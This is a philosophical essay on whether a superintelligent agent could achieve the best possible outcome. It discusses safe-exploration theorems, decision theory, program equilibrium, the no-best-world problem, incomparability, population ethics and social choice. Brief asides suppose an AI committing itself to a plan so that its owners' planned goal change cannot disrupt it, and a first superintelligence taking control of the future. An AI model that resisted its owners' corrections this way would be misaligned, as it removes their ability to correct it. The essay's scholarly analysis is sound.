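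Someone who knows more than the rescuers may disagree with them and still not know what is best. In another version of the case, an adviser knows how the water will behave, but not where the miners are. If both shafts stay open, the first rush of water will seal A and flood B. If the rescuers block A, the sandbags will eventually give way and only one miner will drown, wherever they are. If they block B, all the water will go into A. The adviser should therefore tell them to block A, which is neither what the rescuers should do given only their own information nor the best action given all the facts. The best action would be to block B if the miners are there, and otherwise to block neither shaft. A superintelligent agent would be in much the same position as this adviser. Its advice could be much better than any we could come up with, and still be certain to miss the best outcome.

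Can the original rescuers save all ten? *An argument against conditional accounts of ability* applies a simple test, on which you can do something if trying to do it would succeed. But a rescuer who tried to save all ten would have to pick a shaft arbitrarily, so her success would depend on luck. It seems best to say that saving everyone is causable, because blocking the right shaft would do it, but not choosable, because she has no good reason to pick that shaft.

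The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz considers a way to take her ignorance into account, which is to rank each course of events by the expected value of what the person does in it. A lucky guess that saves ten then counts for five, and leaving both shafts open counts for nine. Leaving both open is the right choice, but hardly anyone would call the death of a miner part of the best possible outcome. This ranking measures how good a decision was, and we still need the ordinary ranking to measure how well things turned out.

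### Learning by trying everything

The rescuers could look for more evidence before they act. But an agent in an unfamiliar world sometimes has to try an action to find out what it does, and some actions can't be undone.

*Asymptotically Optimal Agents* (Lattimore and Hutter, 2011) gives two definitions of learning to act perfectly. An agent is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment whose rules a computer could calculate, the gap between the reward it can expect and the most it could expect from its current situation shrinks to zero with probability 1. *Weak* asymptotic optimality requires only that the gap, averaged over time, shrink to zero, so the agent may keep making mistakes as long as they become rare. As Leike and Hutter pointed out, an agent can meet this weaker criterion by walking into a trap.

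Lattimore and Hutter proved that no agent in their setting could meet the strong version. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) later described an agent that meets it in all computable probabilistic environments, provided that the agent looks only a limited distance ahead.

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, went on to prove that in a dangerous world, an agent that explores enough to be asymptotically optimal is almost certain to end up destroyed or incapacitated. For the strong version, the proof goes roughly like this:

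1. Take any course of action the agent could follow, such as jumping off the nearest cliff, in any kind of situation that keeps coming up. Suppose that the agent does it only seven times and then never again.
2. There is a computable environment that looks exactly like the real one until somebody jumps for the eighth time, and then gives the maximum reward for ever.
3. The agent's experience can't tell it which of the two environments it is in. If it never jumps again, it will for ever miss the greatest reward available in the second one, so it isn't asymptotically optimal.
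4. The same is true of any other number of jumps. The agent must therefore go on trying everything, in every situation that keeps coming up, without end.
5. If some of these trials have at least a fixed chance ε of destroying it, the chance that it survives *n* of them is at most (1 − ε)<sup>*n*</sup>, which shrinks to zero.

If ε is one in a thousand, the agent has a 37% chance of surviving a thousand trials and less than a 0.005% chance of surviving ten thousand.

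The proof needs the agent to treat every computable environment as possible. It also assumes that the real world doesn't offer nearly maximal rewards forever, since an agent that had found such rewards could safely stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues say that the result holds without this second assumption for every asymptotically optimal agent known when they wrote. Researchers often avoid the problem by assuming that an agent can get from any state to any other, so that every mistake is reversible. This makes the mathematics easier, but it excludes irreversible mistakes, which matter most.

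The agent escapes destruction only if destruction becomes *inaccessible*, meaning roughly that nothing the agent could do would have a real chance of bringing it about. Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated, because anything able to do much in the real world can usually find a way to destroy itself. The word may be too strong, since an agent with secure copies on several continents could be both very safe and very powerful. But that agent would count as incapacitated only if it couldn't destroy itself even on purpose, and few well-protected agents would meet that condition.

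The theorem applies to any event, including good ones. If an asymptotically optimal agent keeps having a real chance to cure a disease, it will eventually cure it, but it may destroy itself first.

An agent can avoid this fate by giving up the guarantee. AIXI, which maximizes expected reward across all computable environments, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. Cohen and colleagues give an example that works like a machine with two buttons. The blue button pays 50 cents every time. The red button pays nothing until some unknown step, then a dollar every time from that step onward. The agent initially believes there is a 50% chance that red never pays and a 25% chance that it pays from the beginning. It values a reward at 90% of the same reward one step earlier.

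On a scale where 1 means a dollar at every step, always pressing blue is worth 0.5. Pressing red once at the start, and then sticking with whichever button looks better, is worth 0.5875, so the agent should try it. But if it presses red at step 100 and gets nothing, there is about a 99% chance that red never pays, and another try is worth at most 0.455. The agent should then press blue for the rest of its life, even if red starts paying at step 101 without the agent knowing.

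This is the miners' choice again, and the agent is surely right. One of the three researchers wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it very unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out.

Another option is to let somebody else explore. Cohen and colleagues describe an agent called Mentee, which sometimes lets a mentor, such as a human expert, choose its action. It does this more often when it expects to learn more. In the long run it does at least as well as the mentor, and the chance that it asks for help falls to zero. In a post about the work, *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, one of the researchers says that exploration isn't safe, so a person or some other trusted party should do it for the agent. Mentee may end up much better than its mentor, but it is guaranteed only to match the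 mentor's performance, which could be far from the best possible.

None of this shows that a superintelligent agent would be reckless. A sensible one would dismiss the idea that the eighth jump off a cliff leads to paradise. But it would be relying on its prior beliefs to decide which experiments to skip, and if those beliefs were wrong, it might never find out.

### Professor Procrastinate

Even an agent that knows all the relevant facts may not be able to rely on itself to follow through. In a 1986 paper, the philosophers Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter discussed Professor Procrastinate, who has been asked to review a friend's book. He is the best person for the job, and the best outcome is that he accepts and writes the review. The second best is that he declines and somebody else writes a duller one. The worst is that he accepts and never writes it, and he knows this would happen if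 he accepted. Nothing would stop him from writing it, but he would keep putting it off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019) traces the example to Holly Smith, who published a version in 1978 under the name Holly Goldman. It also describes the two main camps. *Possibilists* say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best thing he can do. *Actualists* say he should decline, because what would actually happen if he declined is better than what would happen if he accepted.

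Both camps can agree about what he is able to do. In one sense, he can write the review because he can take each step when the time comes. He can accept today, and next month he will be able to sit down and write. In another sense, he can't, because nothing he wants or intends today would lead him to write it next month. Goldman originally used the first sense of ability but later rejected it, because it is pointless to recommend a plan to someone who can't use the recommendation.

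Each answer has uncomfortable consequences. If the stakes are high enough, the possibilist tells the professor to accept even though accepting will lead to disaster. If a murderer will kill ten people tomorrow unless he kills one today, the actualist says he ought to kill one today, even though he could easily kill nobody on either day. In *Knowing Yourself*, Baker thinks each side shows that the other is absurd, and attributes this to an inconsistent picture of free will. We treat our own habits both as facts about the situation, like the weather, and as things we could change just by deciding to.

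Jackson and Pargetter took a third view, which suits the question of what is possible. They separated how to evaluate options from which options to evaluate, a distinction that *The Stakes of the Actualism-Possibilism Dispute* (2009) also emphasizes. If the options are "accept" and "decline", the professor ought to decline. If they include whole plans, he ought to accept and write. These instructions conflict, but he can still do everything he ought. If he accepted and wrote, it would be false that he would fail to write after accepting, so he would have had no duty to decline.

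*Chancy Decisions and Actualist Obligations* (2009) argues that this reply fails if the professor is overwhelmingly likely, but not certain, to let his friend down. He might accept and then write the review, even though he was very likely not to. The post answers that he should decline, because he can choose only his next act, not a whole sequence of acts at once.

The professor's reliability affects the answer in the same way as the rescuers' evidence. Suppose a review by him is worth 10, a duller one 6 and no review 0. If he has a probability *p* of writing the review after accepting, accepting is worth 10*p* on average, so he should accept only if *p* is above 0.6.

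A superintelligent agent might have no trouble with deadlines, but it could still have reason to distrust its later self. For example, its owners might plan to change its goals next year, which would ruin any plan that required it to keep its current goals for a decade. Intelligence would help, because a clever agent could find ways to commit itself to a plan. Even the professor could give a friend $1,000 to keep if the review is late. If that would make him write the review, he can choose today to both accept it and write it.

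But we should be careful about letting an agent's own faults limit what counts as possible for it. Otherwise, a worse agent could more easily achieve the best possible outcome, and a thoroughly unreliable one could achieve it by doing nothing.

### Two very capable agents

Other agents can put an outcome out of reach even when nobody is ignorant or unreliable. Imagine that two superintelligent agents each manage a country's fishing fleet, and that each cares only about its own country's income. The fleets share a sea for one season, and each agent must decide, without knowing the other's decision, whether to limit its catch. The payoffs, in billions of dollars, are those of a prisoner's dilemma:

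| | B limits its catch | B overfishes |
|---|---|---|
| **A limits its catch** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 5 |
| **A overfishes** | A gets 5, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If B limits its catch, A earns 5 by overfishing and only 3 by limiting its own. If B overfishes, A earns 1 by overfishing and nothing by limiting its catch. So whatever B does, A earns more by overfishing, and the same is true for B. Both overfish and earn 1 each, though they could have earned 3 each if both had limited their catch.

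Neither agent has miscalculated, so making them cleverer wouldn't obviously help. They would only see more quickly that overfishing is in their individual interest. Together they could each get 3, but the most either can guarantee itself alone is 1.

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued in 1983 that sufficiently rational players would escape the dilemma, and called their way of thinking *superrationality*. If A and B reason in exactly the same way about the same problem, they will reach the same decision. Either both limit their catch and get 3 each, or neither does and they get 1 each, so each should limit its catch.

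The agents needn't be perfect copies for this to work. If each expects the other to act as it does with probability *p*, then limiting the catch is worth 3*p* on average and overfishing is worth *p* + 5(1 − *p*). Limiting the catch is better when

$$3p > 5 - 4p, \quad \text{or} \quad p > \tfrac{5}{7} \approx 0.71.$$

Many decision theorists reject this reasoning. A's decision doesn't cause B's, and whatever B has decided, A would earn more by overfishing. On their view, A's decision is only evidence about what B will do, and A shouldn't limit its catch just to get evidence that B will limit its own. Even if these theorists are wrong, two agents that different companies built in different ways might not think alike closely enough for this reasoning to apply.

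If the agents are computer programs that can read each other's code, they can cooperate without relying on superrationality. Both countries could run a program that limits the catch if the other program is identical to itself and otherwise overfishes. Each would then get 3, and a country that switched to a program that always overfishes would get only 1. The economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz called this kind of arrangement a *program equilibrium* in 2004. Its weakness is that any difference between the programs, even a comma, would lead both to overfish. Other researchers have since designed programs that cooperate if they can prove that the other one will. A theorem in logic by Martin Löb shows that two such programs, with enough time to search, will find the proofs and cooperate, even though each one's cooperation depends on the other's.

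Reading each other's code therefore lets the countries secure the better outcome, but doesn't guarantee that they will. If both countries run programs that always overfish, neither gains by switching alone. Each country also has to be sure that the code it reads is the code the other will run. Superintelligent agents could also change the payoffs in ways people already do, such as by signing treaties with penalties.

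There may be no dilemma if there is only one superintelligent agent. The person who suggested the strange email expected the first one to take control of the future before anyone could build a second. Another person doubted this, partly because it is often easier to defend a place than to supply an attack on it. Neither had much evidence. A single agent would avoid the fishing problem, but it would still have to deal with people, whose choices also depend on what they expect it to do.

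### How much room is there above us?

Even with all these limits, a superintelligent agent could do far better than people. Whether it would depends on how much room there is for improvement above human performance, which Grace calls headroom. She guesses that there is a lot but regards the question as open, and the amount clearly varies by task.

She sees little headroom where people already know what the best performance looks like and can get close to it, as in noughts and crosses or solving a Rubik's cube. She also sees little for things that are already nearly as good as they can be, like forks, which she puts at 95%. Very difficult problems can also have little headroom, if doing better would quickly take an impossible amount of computation or if chaos makes prediction hopeless. She sees more where people think slowly or use clumsy methods. For example, we can hold only a few digits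 in our heads, so it was predictable that machines would beat us at arithmetic.

Contests are harder to classify because there is plenty of room to beat an opponent but perhaps none for both sides to gain. A brilliant AI prosecutor might win every case against human lawyers, but if the defence has an equally brilliant AI, the verdicts could be much as they were before.

Grace also doubts that people's power comes from their individual intelligence. A genius in the Stone Age might struggle all day to get a pot of water, while a person of average intelligence today can order drinks from across the ocean, because he inherits what millions of others worked out. Even with John von Neumann's help, the Manhattan Project took about a hundred thousand people several years. So we shouldn't expect a machine a bit smarter than one person to outdo a whole society.

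This is a good argument about machines that are only somewhat smarter than the smartest people, which is what Grace means by "superhuman", but it is weaker against superintelligence as Bostrom defines it. Grace expects AI systems to be better than people at absorbing what others have learned and at working together, which she argues are the real source of power.

Yudkowsky accepts that a superintelligence would have limits but warns against taking comfort from them. He compares it to a supernova, which isn't infinitely hot but is still far too hot for an ordinary flame-retardant suit to protect anyone. He also thinks we couldn't predict the direction of a superintelligence's errors. It might not know exactly how many hydrogen atoms are in the Sun, but we couldn't improve its estimate by pointing out that hydrogen is light, because it would already have taken that into account.

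This may well be right, but it is about how a superintelligence compares with us, and the best possible outcome is a different standard. Where there is little room to improve on what people can do, a superintelligent agent may get close to the best outcome, but people can too, so they hardly need the agent. Where there is a lot of room, as there may be in medicine or the design of institutions, an agent could do far better than us and still leave most of the possible improvement unmade. We couldn't tell how far its results fell short without knowing what the best result was.

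## Is there a single best outcome?

When we measure how far a result falls short of the best possible outcome, we assume that a best outcome exists. There may be none, even if we know exactly which outcomes are possible and have settled what makes one better than another.

### The wine that keeps improving

The philosopher John Pollock imagined a bottle of wine that gets better forever. Suppose its owner is immortal, and that drinking it in year *n* is worth 1 − 1/*n*. Drinking it in the first year is worth 0, in the second 0.5, and in the hundredth 0.99. Whichever year she picks, the next would have been better, so no year is best. If she always waits for a better year, she will never drink the wine and will get nothing from it.

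The lack of a best year to drink the wine needn't bother her much, because drinking it in year 1,000 gets her within 0.001 of the value she could get in any later year. The problem would be more serious if the wine were worth *n* in year *n*. Year 1,000 would then be only a thousandth as good as year 1,000,000, and every other year would compare just as badly with some later year.

A standard theorem gives a condition that guarantees a best outcome: the ranking is continuous, and the feasible set is compact (and not empty). *Continuous* means, roughly, that small changes to an outcome never make its value jump. *Compact* means that from any endless sequence of outcomes in the set, we can pick out an endless series that closes in on some outcome, and that this outcome is in the set too. If value is a number, the proof is short:

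1. Take a sequence of outcomes whose values climb toward the lowest ceiling that no outcome exceeds. If there is no ceiling, take one whose values climb for ever.
2. Because the set is compact, some of these outcomes close in on an outcome that is also in the set.
3. Because the ranking is continuous, that outcome's value must be what the others were climbing toward. It can't be infinite, so there was a ceiling after all, and this outcome reaches it.

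The values 0, 1/2, 2/3 and so on close in on 1, but no year is worth 1. We can make the owner's options compact by adding "never drink it" as the outcome that longer and longer waits close in on. But then the value drops from nearly 1 to 0 at that point, so the ranking isn't continuous. (The condition isn't necessary. If the wine peaks in year seven and then turns to vinegar, year seven is best however long she could have waited.)

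If there are finitely many outcomes, we can compare every pair, and the comparisons never form a cycle, then we can find a best outcome by going through the list and keeping the better of each two. The number of outcomes may well be finite, because physicists generally think that a finite region with finite energy has only finitely many distinguishable states. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *No Easy Eutopia*, estimate that the part of the universe our civilisation could ever affect contains about 20 billion galaxies. Vinding, in *The future of growth*, quotes an estimate by Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman that no civilisation could keep doubling its computing power at the pace of recent decades for more than 600 years, even if it spread through space at the speed of light.

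Endless time would complicate this, since even two states can follow each other in infinitely many ways. The set of endless histories is still compact if we count two histories as close when they match for a long time from the start. But the ranking is continuous only if the far future matters less and less, as it would if we discounted it. If the owner of the wine values everything 1% less for each year's delay, years ten and eleven tie for best, though this doesn't show that discounting is right.

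So a finite reachable universe with a finite history probably has a best outcome, provided that the ranking compares every pair of outcomes and has no cycles.

### Jove, Juno and Thor

The wine's owner has unlimited time, but philosophers of religion have studied an agent with no limits at all. They usually define God as all-knowing, all-powerful and perfectly good, so he could create the best possible world if there were one. Leibniz thought there was one, and that God had chosen it.

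Rowe (2002), in *Can God be Free?*, argues that there is a problem for God whether or not there is a best world. If there is one, a perfect being would have to create it, so God wasn't free to create a different world or none at all. The philosopher Robert Adams had argued that God has no duty to create the best world. Rowe replies that if God did less than his best, that would still be inconsistent with perfection.

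Thomas Aquinas thought that God could always have created a better world. Rowe argues that if there is no best world to create, God can't both exist and have created a world. He relies on the principle that if an all-knowing being creates a world when it could have created a better one, there could be a morally better being. Without a best world, this principle applies to whatever God creates, but God is supposed to be a being that nobody could morally surpass.

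*How an Unsurpassable Being Can Create a Surpassable World* (Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, 1994) had already challenged this kind of principle with a story about three gods. Jove has unlimited knowledge and power, and sees that for every world he could create, there is a better one. He sets aside the unacceptable worlds, such as those where some lives aren't worth living, and numbers the rest from the worst upward. Then he builds a machine that picks a number at random. It picks 777, and he creates that world.

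Juno builds an identical machine, which picks world 999. Her world is better than Jove's, but she was only luckier, so she isn't morally better than he is. Thor doesn't use a machine. He chooses world 888 because it is better than world 777. But if his rule is never to create a world when there is a better one, he must also reject world 888 and every world above it, so he creates nothing. Jove is right to reject that rule. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder admit at the end that Jove never needed the machine and could have picked world 777 himself.

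The machine couldn't give every number the same chance, because infinitely many equal chances never add up to 1, so some numbers would have to be more likely than others. Whatever machine Jove built, he could have built a better one that added a thousand to each number the first one picked. The Howard-Snyders accept that there may be no best machine, and they don't think Jove is any less good for not building one.

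Rowe answered that Thor is better than Jove because Thor wasn't prepared to settle for any world below 888. Howard-Snyder and Howard-Snyder, in *The Real Problem of No Best World*, ask whether Thor has a reason for drawing the line there, and doubt that the story is coherent either way. If he rejects world 887 because there are better ones, he has the same reason to reject 888. If he has no reason, it is hard to see why he deserves credit for drawing the line.

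*Why an unsurpassable being cannot create a surpassable world* (2005) raises further problems for Jove. Kraay (2005), in *William L. Rowe's A Priori Argument for Atheism*, finds none of the published replies to Rowe decisive, but thinks Rowe's argument needs more defence than Rowe gave it. Brown and Nagasawa, in *The Best of All Possible Worlds*, argue that a duty not to create a less-than-best world is plausible only if there is a best world.

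That seems right, since we can't reasonably blame somebody for failing to do the best thing when there is no best thing. But the lack of a best option doesn't excuse every choice. If Jove had created world 1 because it came first, he would look lazy, yet the Howard-Snyders' argument seems to imply that he would be blameless.

Whatever we think of Jove's character, he has as much intelligence and power as anything could have, and he still can't produce the best world. If there is no best outcome, nothing could produce it, so a superintelligent agent is neither necessary nor sufficient for producing it in any useful sense.

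### The surgeon and the cellist

Even a short list of options can lack a best one if some of them can't be ranked against each other. Suppose a student could become a surgeon or a cellist, and neither career would be better for her. If the two careers were exactly equally good, surgery with an extra $1,000 a year would be better than the cello, but it may well not be.

In *Maximization and the Act of Choice* (1997), the economist Amartya Sen distinguished two possible meanings of "best" in such cases. An optimum is at least as good as every other option, while a *maximal* option only needs to have no other option better than it.

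An option is optimal if it is at least as good as every other option, and maximal if no other option is better. When every pair of options can be compared, the optimal and maximal options are the same. But suppose a student can choose surgery, better-paid surgery or the cello, and neither surgical career can be compared with the cello. Better-paid surgery and the cello are both maximal, ordinary surgery isn't because better-paid surgery is better, and no option is optimal.

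Sen used the story of Buridan's ass, a donkey that starves between two haystacks because it can't decide which to eat. If the donkey can't rank the haystacks, neither is optimal, and a donkey that insisted on an optimal meal would go hungry. But both haystacks are maximal, and starving is worse than either, so the donkey should eat one of them. A finite list always has at least one maximal option if "better than" never forms a cycle, whereas the wine has no maximal year.

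The philosopher Ruth Chang argues that options like the student's can be compared even though neither is better and they aren't equal. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), she asks whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Neither seems to have been, but they aren't equal either, because a slightly more creative Mozart wouldn't clearly have been more creative than Michelangelo. Mozart was obviously more creative than a dreadful sculptor whom Chang calls Talentlessi, so those two can be compared. We can imagine a row of sculptors from Talentlessi to Michelangelo, each slightly more creative than the last. It would be odd if one small improvement made comparison with Mozart impossible, so Chang concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo can be compared too. She says they are *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

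A sceptic can answer that "more creative" is vague, like "bald", and that vague words mislead us in long series of small steps. But even if the student's two careers were on a par, neither would be at least as good as the other in Sen's sense, so she would still have two maximal careers and no optimal one.

She also has to be careful about changing her mind. She might give up better-paid surgery for the cello, and later give up the cello for surgery at the ordinary salary. Neither swap is for something worse, but she ends up $1,000 a year poorer than if she had made neither.

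### An endless street

Adding up the good in each outcome does not let us compare outcomes if the universe contains infinitely many people, as Bostrom pointed out in *Infinite Ethics* (2011). If infinitely many of them have good lives, the total is infinite, and it is still infinite after we save a million more. If infinitely many also have bad lives, the total is infinity minus infinity, which is undefined. In either case, an agent that cared only about the total would have no reason to do anything.

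We might hope to do better by looking at who gains and who loses. Take a street with infinitely many houses and one person in each. Plan A heats every tenth house, and plan B heats nine houses out of ten. Someone with heating has a wellbeing of 1 and someone without it has 0. Plan B certainly looks better, but consider what happens when people swap houses:

1. Under plan A, infinitely many houses are warm and infinitely many are cold. There is therefore a way of rearranging the residents so that everybody who would be warm under plan B is warm, and so is one extra person.
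2. Compared with plan B, the rearranged plan A makes one person better off and nobody worse off, so it is better.
3. In the same way, we can rearrange the residents under plan B so that everybody who would be warm under plan A is warm, plus one extra person. The rearranged plan B is therefore better than plan A.
4. If it makes no difference who lives in which house, plan A is better than plan B, and plan B is better than plan A.

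At least one of these assumptions has to be given up. The philosopher Amanda Askell reached a related result from weaker assumptions in her thesis *Pareto Principles in Infinite Ethics* (2018). She kept the principle that a world is better if some people are better off and nobody is worse off, and concluded that a great many pairs of infinite worlds are incomparable.

This needn't be a problem for someone who can affect only a finite part of the universe. She can add up only the differences she makes, so heating one more house counts for 1, however long the street is. But if there is even a small chance that her actions affect infinitely many people, the problem returns.

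### Mere addition

Finite numbers of people can also cause trouble, if different people exist in different outcomes. Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) contains the best-known example, the *mere addition paradox*. Here is a version with numbers, on a scale where a life above 0 is worth living:

- **A:** a billion people, all at 100.
- **A+:** the same billion people at 101, and another billion at 20.
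- **B:** the same two billion people, all at 80.

A+ seems better than A, because everybody in A gains a little and the extra people have lives worth living. B seems better than A+, because it has a higher total, a higher average and no inequality. But many people think that A is better than B, because everybody in A has a much better life than anybody in B. If all three judgements are correct, each outcome is worse than one of the others. Then there is no best outcome, or even a maximal one, in a list of three. (In Parfit's version the first billion stay at 100, so that A+ is merely no worse than A. Later philosophers added a gain for them to tighten the circle.)

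If we give up the judgement that A is better than B, we can repeat the argument, doubling the population and cutting everybody's wellbeing by a fifth each time. After twenty rounds, about a million billion people have a wellbeing level of 1.15, and we have to call this outcome better than A. Parfit called this the Repugnant Conclusion.

Any single formula for the value of a population breaks the circle. One formula adds up everybody's wellbeing, and another takes the average. A *critical-level* formula adds up how far each person is above some level and subtracts how far the others fall below it. The totals here are in billions:

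| Formula | A | A+ | B | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | 100 | 121 | 160 | B |
| Average | 100 | 60.5 | 80 | A |
| Critical level of 70 | 30 | −19 | 20 | A |

Once we choose a formula, there is a best outcome, but each formula has unwelcome results in other cases. With a critical level of 70, adding ten people with pleasant lives at 50 makes the world worse by 200, while adding one person in torment at −100 makes it worse by only 170, so we would have to prefer adding the person in torment.

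Some philosophers hoped to find a cleverer formula. Gustaf Arrhenius proved a series of theorems that limit how far this can go. In *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics* (2011), he lists five conditions, which are roughly these:

- A population in which everybody is equally well off is better than one of the same size in which everybody is worse off.
- A slight gain for one person doesn't justify reducing a sufficiently large number of other people from very good lives to barely good ones.
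- It is no worse to have everybody at one level than to have one person slightly above it and a sufficiently large number of people below it.
- There is some number of bad lives such that adding them is never better than adding people with lives worth living, however many of those there are.
- There is some population with very good lives such that adding it is at least as good as adding certain terrible lives along with any number of barely good ones.

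No ranking can meet all five conditions without placing some outcomes in a cycle. Leaving some outcomes unranked doesn't avoid this, because the conditions require comparisons.

The theorem leaves open whether there is a best outcome. Ranking outcomes by total wellbeing violates only the last condition, and it still gives a best outcome if only finitely many outcomes are feasible. But anyone who picks a best outcome from all possible populations has to accept something most people find very hard to believe.

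### Ties

If any outcome is best, an enormous number are probably tied for best. An outcome is a complete course of events, so moving one pebble on a lifeless planet gives a different outcome, and presumably not a better or worse one.

If several outcomes tie for best, a superintelligent agent is necessary only if all of them require one. Suppose a superintelligent agent cures the last serious disease in 2060 in one outcome, and a team of human researchers does it in the same year in another. If only people's health counts, these outcomes tie, and the necessity claim is false. If it also counts that people achieved something by themselves, the human version is better. If it counts that the researchers could have spent their lives playing with their children instead, the agent's version may be better.

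Someone who argues that a human-produced version ties for best must still show that it is feasible. A defender of the necessity claim has to show more, because she must rule out every version not produced by a superintelligent agent.

### Nearly the best

Perhaps we should settle for an outcome close to the best. For example, the top category in the 2022 online essay about the long-run future covers outcomes in which people realise at least 95% of the future's potential value.

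A percentage requires more than a ranking, though. When the town council ranks the clinic above the school and the school above the bridge, we can't tell whether the school has 95% of the clinic's value or 5%. We need a *cardinal* scale, on which the sizes of the gaps between options are meaningful. We also need to know where zero is. A day at 20°C isn't twice as warm as one at 10°C, because zero on that scale is only the freezing point of water. Finally, the scale needs a maximum value for the percentage to be measured against.

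Moorhouse and MacAskill supply all of these. They give extinction a value of 0 and a "best feasible future" a value of 1, and measure everything else by gambles. A future in between has value *p* if getting it for certain is exactly as good as

$$\text{a chance } p \text{ of the best feasible future and a chance } 1-p \text{ of extinction.}$$

A *near-best* future, also called a eutopia, has a value of at least 0.9, and a *mostly-great* future has a value of at least 0.5. So a future is not mostly great if a coin toss between the best feasible future and extinction would be better than getting that future for certain.

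This scale exists only if the ranking meets certain conditions. It must compare every pair of gambles and contain no cycles. It must also be continuous in a way that rules out infinitely good outcomes, and mixing two gambles with the same third one must not change which is better. Moorhouse and MacAskill acknowledge that some moral views don't meet these conditions. Those include any view on which the student's two careers can't be compared, or on which A, A+ and B form a cycle. So the idea of a near-best future doesn't help with most of the ways a best outcome can fail to exist.

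Moorhouse and MacAskill define the best feasible future as one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. That percentile exists even if there is always something better, but outcomes above it may be far better. Suppose a raffle has 100,000 tickets, of which one wins $1,000,000, the next twenty win $100 and the rest win nothing. The 99.99th percentile is the tenth-best ticket, so the best feasible prize is $100, one ten-thousandth of the top prize. A superintelligent agent that could reliably find the million-dollar ticket would therefore exceed the best feasible outcome, unless whoever calculated the percentiles had already allowed for such an agent.

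How hard it is to get near the top depends mostly on whether value is *bounded*, meaning that there is some amount that no outcome could exceed. One reader of the 2022 essay gave under 1% or over 10% for the same kind of future, depending on whether value is bounded. A simple comparison shows why the answer could change so much. If value is proportional to the number of galaxies full of good lives, a near-best future needs at least 18 billion of the 20 billion we could reach. But suppose that *n* such galaxies are worth

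$$f(n) = 1 - \frac{1}{n+1}.$$

Then one galaxy is already worth 0.5 and nine are worth 0.9, and the other 20 billion or so add hardly anything.

Moorhouse and MacAskill call a view *fussy* if it makes mostly-great futures a narrow target, and *easygoing* if it makes them a broad one. Their test case is "common-sense utopia", in which a hundred billion people at a time live free and wonderfully happy lives, mostly on an unspoiled Earth, with peace, abundance and hardly any animal suffering. If value is proportional to the resources that people use well, this utopia is worth almost nothing compared with the best feasible future. On that view, even a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, would be far better than the utopia. Many people will see this as a good reason to believe that value is bounded.

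But Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that most bounded views are fussy too. If the bound applies to the whole universe, the value we can add depends on what happens elsewhere. If there were already a trillion galaxies of happy aliens, the curve above would be almost straight over the part we can affect, and we would again need about 18 billion galaxies to get 90% of the value we could add.

We could apply the bound only to the difference humanity makes. The result then depends on how we combine good and bad. If we apply *f* to the good galaxies and the bad ones separately and then subtract, a single galaxy of misery among 20 billion good ones cuts the value from about 1 to about 0.5. If we subtract the bad galaxies from the good ones first and then apply *f*, that one galaxy hardly matters. But then a future with a million galaxies of misery and a million and nine good ones is near-best, while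 without the extra nine it is no better than extinction. Moorhouse and MacAskill think this second kind of view is probably easygoing, but they find it implausible.

A future could also go wrong in ways unrelated to its size. They suggest that a future's value may be more like a product of several factors than a sum, so that one low factor makes the total low. If diversity matters, a world of happy, free people who are all identical might be an example. With five factors between 0 and 1, four perfect scores and one of 0.1 give an average of 0.82 but a product of only 0.1. If each factor is independent and equally likely to take any value in that range, a future better than three quarters of the others scores about 0.034, which is only 7% of the roughly 0.48 scored by a future at the 99.9th percentile.

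They also expect the best uses of resources to be far better than nearly all others. In one survey they cite, more than half of respondents said their most intense experience was at least twice as intense as their second most intense. This supports the claim only weakly, because the survey relies on people's memories of their own lives and the claim is about how to use whole galaxies.

Moorhouse and MacAskill's case against easygoing views is strongest if we accept their way of measuring value. Someone who would never give up common-sense utopia for a gamble with a high chance of extinction can treat that preference as evidence that this utopia is close to the best outcome, and keep looking for a scale that ranks it there. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitive. A comment in *Better futures discussion thread with Fin Moorhouse* also warns against thinking of a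 future with a tiny fraction of the best feasible value as barren or hollow. Such a future might be our own world with all the harm and pain removed.

If only a narrow range of futures is near-best, people are unlikely to reach one by accident, and Moorhouse and MacAskill think a society that reached one must have aimed for it. This somewhat supports the view that a near-best future takes deliberate planning, but a society of ordinary people can plan too.

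## By whose standard is an outcome best?

The town council's choice between a clinic, a school and a bridge depended on who the councillors were. Even if every ranking puts one outcome clearly first, "the best possible outcome" doesn't refer to anything definite until we say whose ranking we mean.

The simplest standard is one person's preferences, but a mayor might most prefer an outcome in which everybody else works for her, and nobody else would have a reason to call that best. People can also be wrong about what will satisfy them. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) describes Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there. The diamond is in box B, so giving Fred the box he asked for doesn't give him what he wanted. A standard based on preferences therefore has to deal with both disagreements and mistakes.

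### Three councillors

Suppose the council has three members, who rank the projects like this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ana** | clinic | school | bridge |
| **Ben** | school | bridge | clinic |
| **Cleo** | bridge | clinic | school |

Ana and Cleo prefer the clinic to the school, Ana and Ben prefer the school to the bridge, and Ben and Cleo prefer the bridge to the clinic. Each councillor's preferences are consistent, but the majority's form a cycle. Whatever the council builds, two of its three members would rather have built something else.

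The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in 1785. They give a lot of power to whoever sets the agenda. If the council first chooses between the clinic and the school, and then between the winner and the bridge, it will build the bridge. If it starts with the school and the bridge, it will build the clinic.

A different voting rule might avoid the problem, but the economist Kenneth Arrow proved around 1950 that every rule has some serious fault. In its usual modern form, his theorem is about rules that turn the rankings of a finite group of people into one collective ranking of three or more options. No such rule can meet all of these conditions:

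- It works whatever rankings people have, and always gives a complete collective ranking with no cycles.
- If everybody prefers one option to another, so does the collective ranking.
- The collective ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place a third.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always become the group's.

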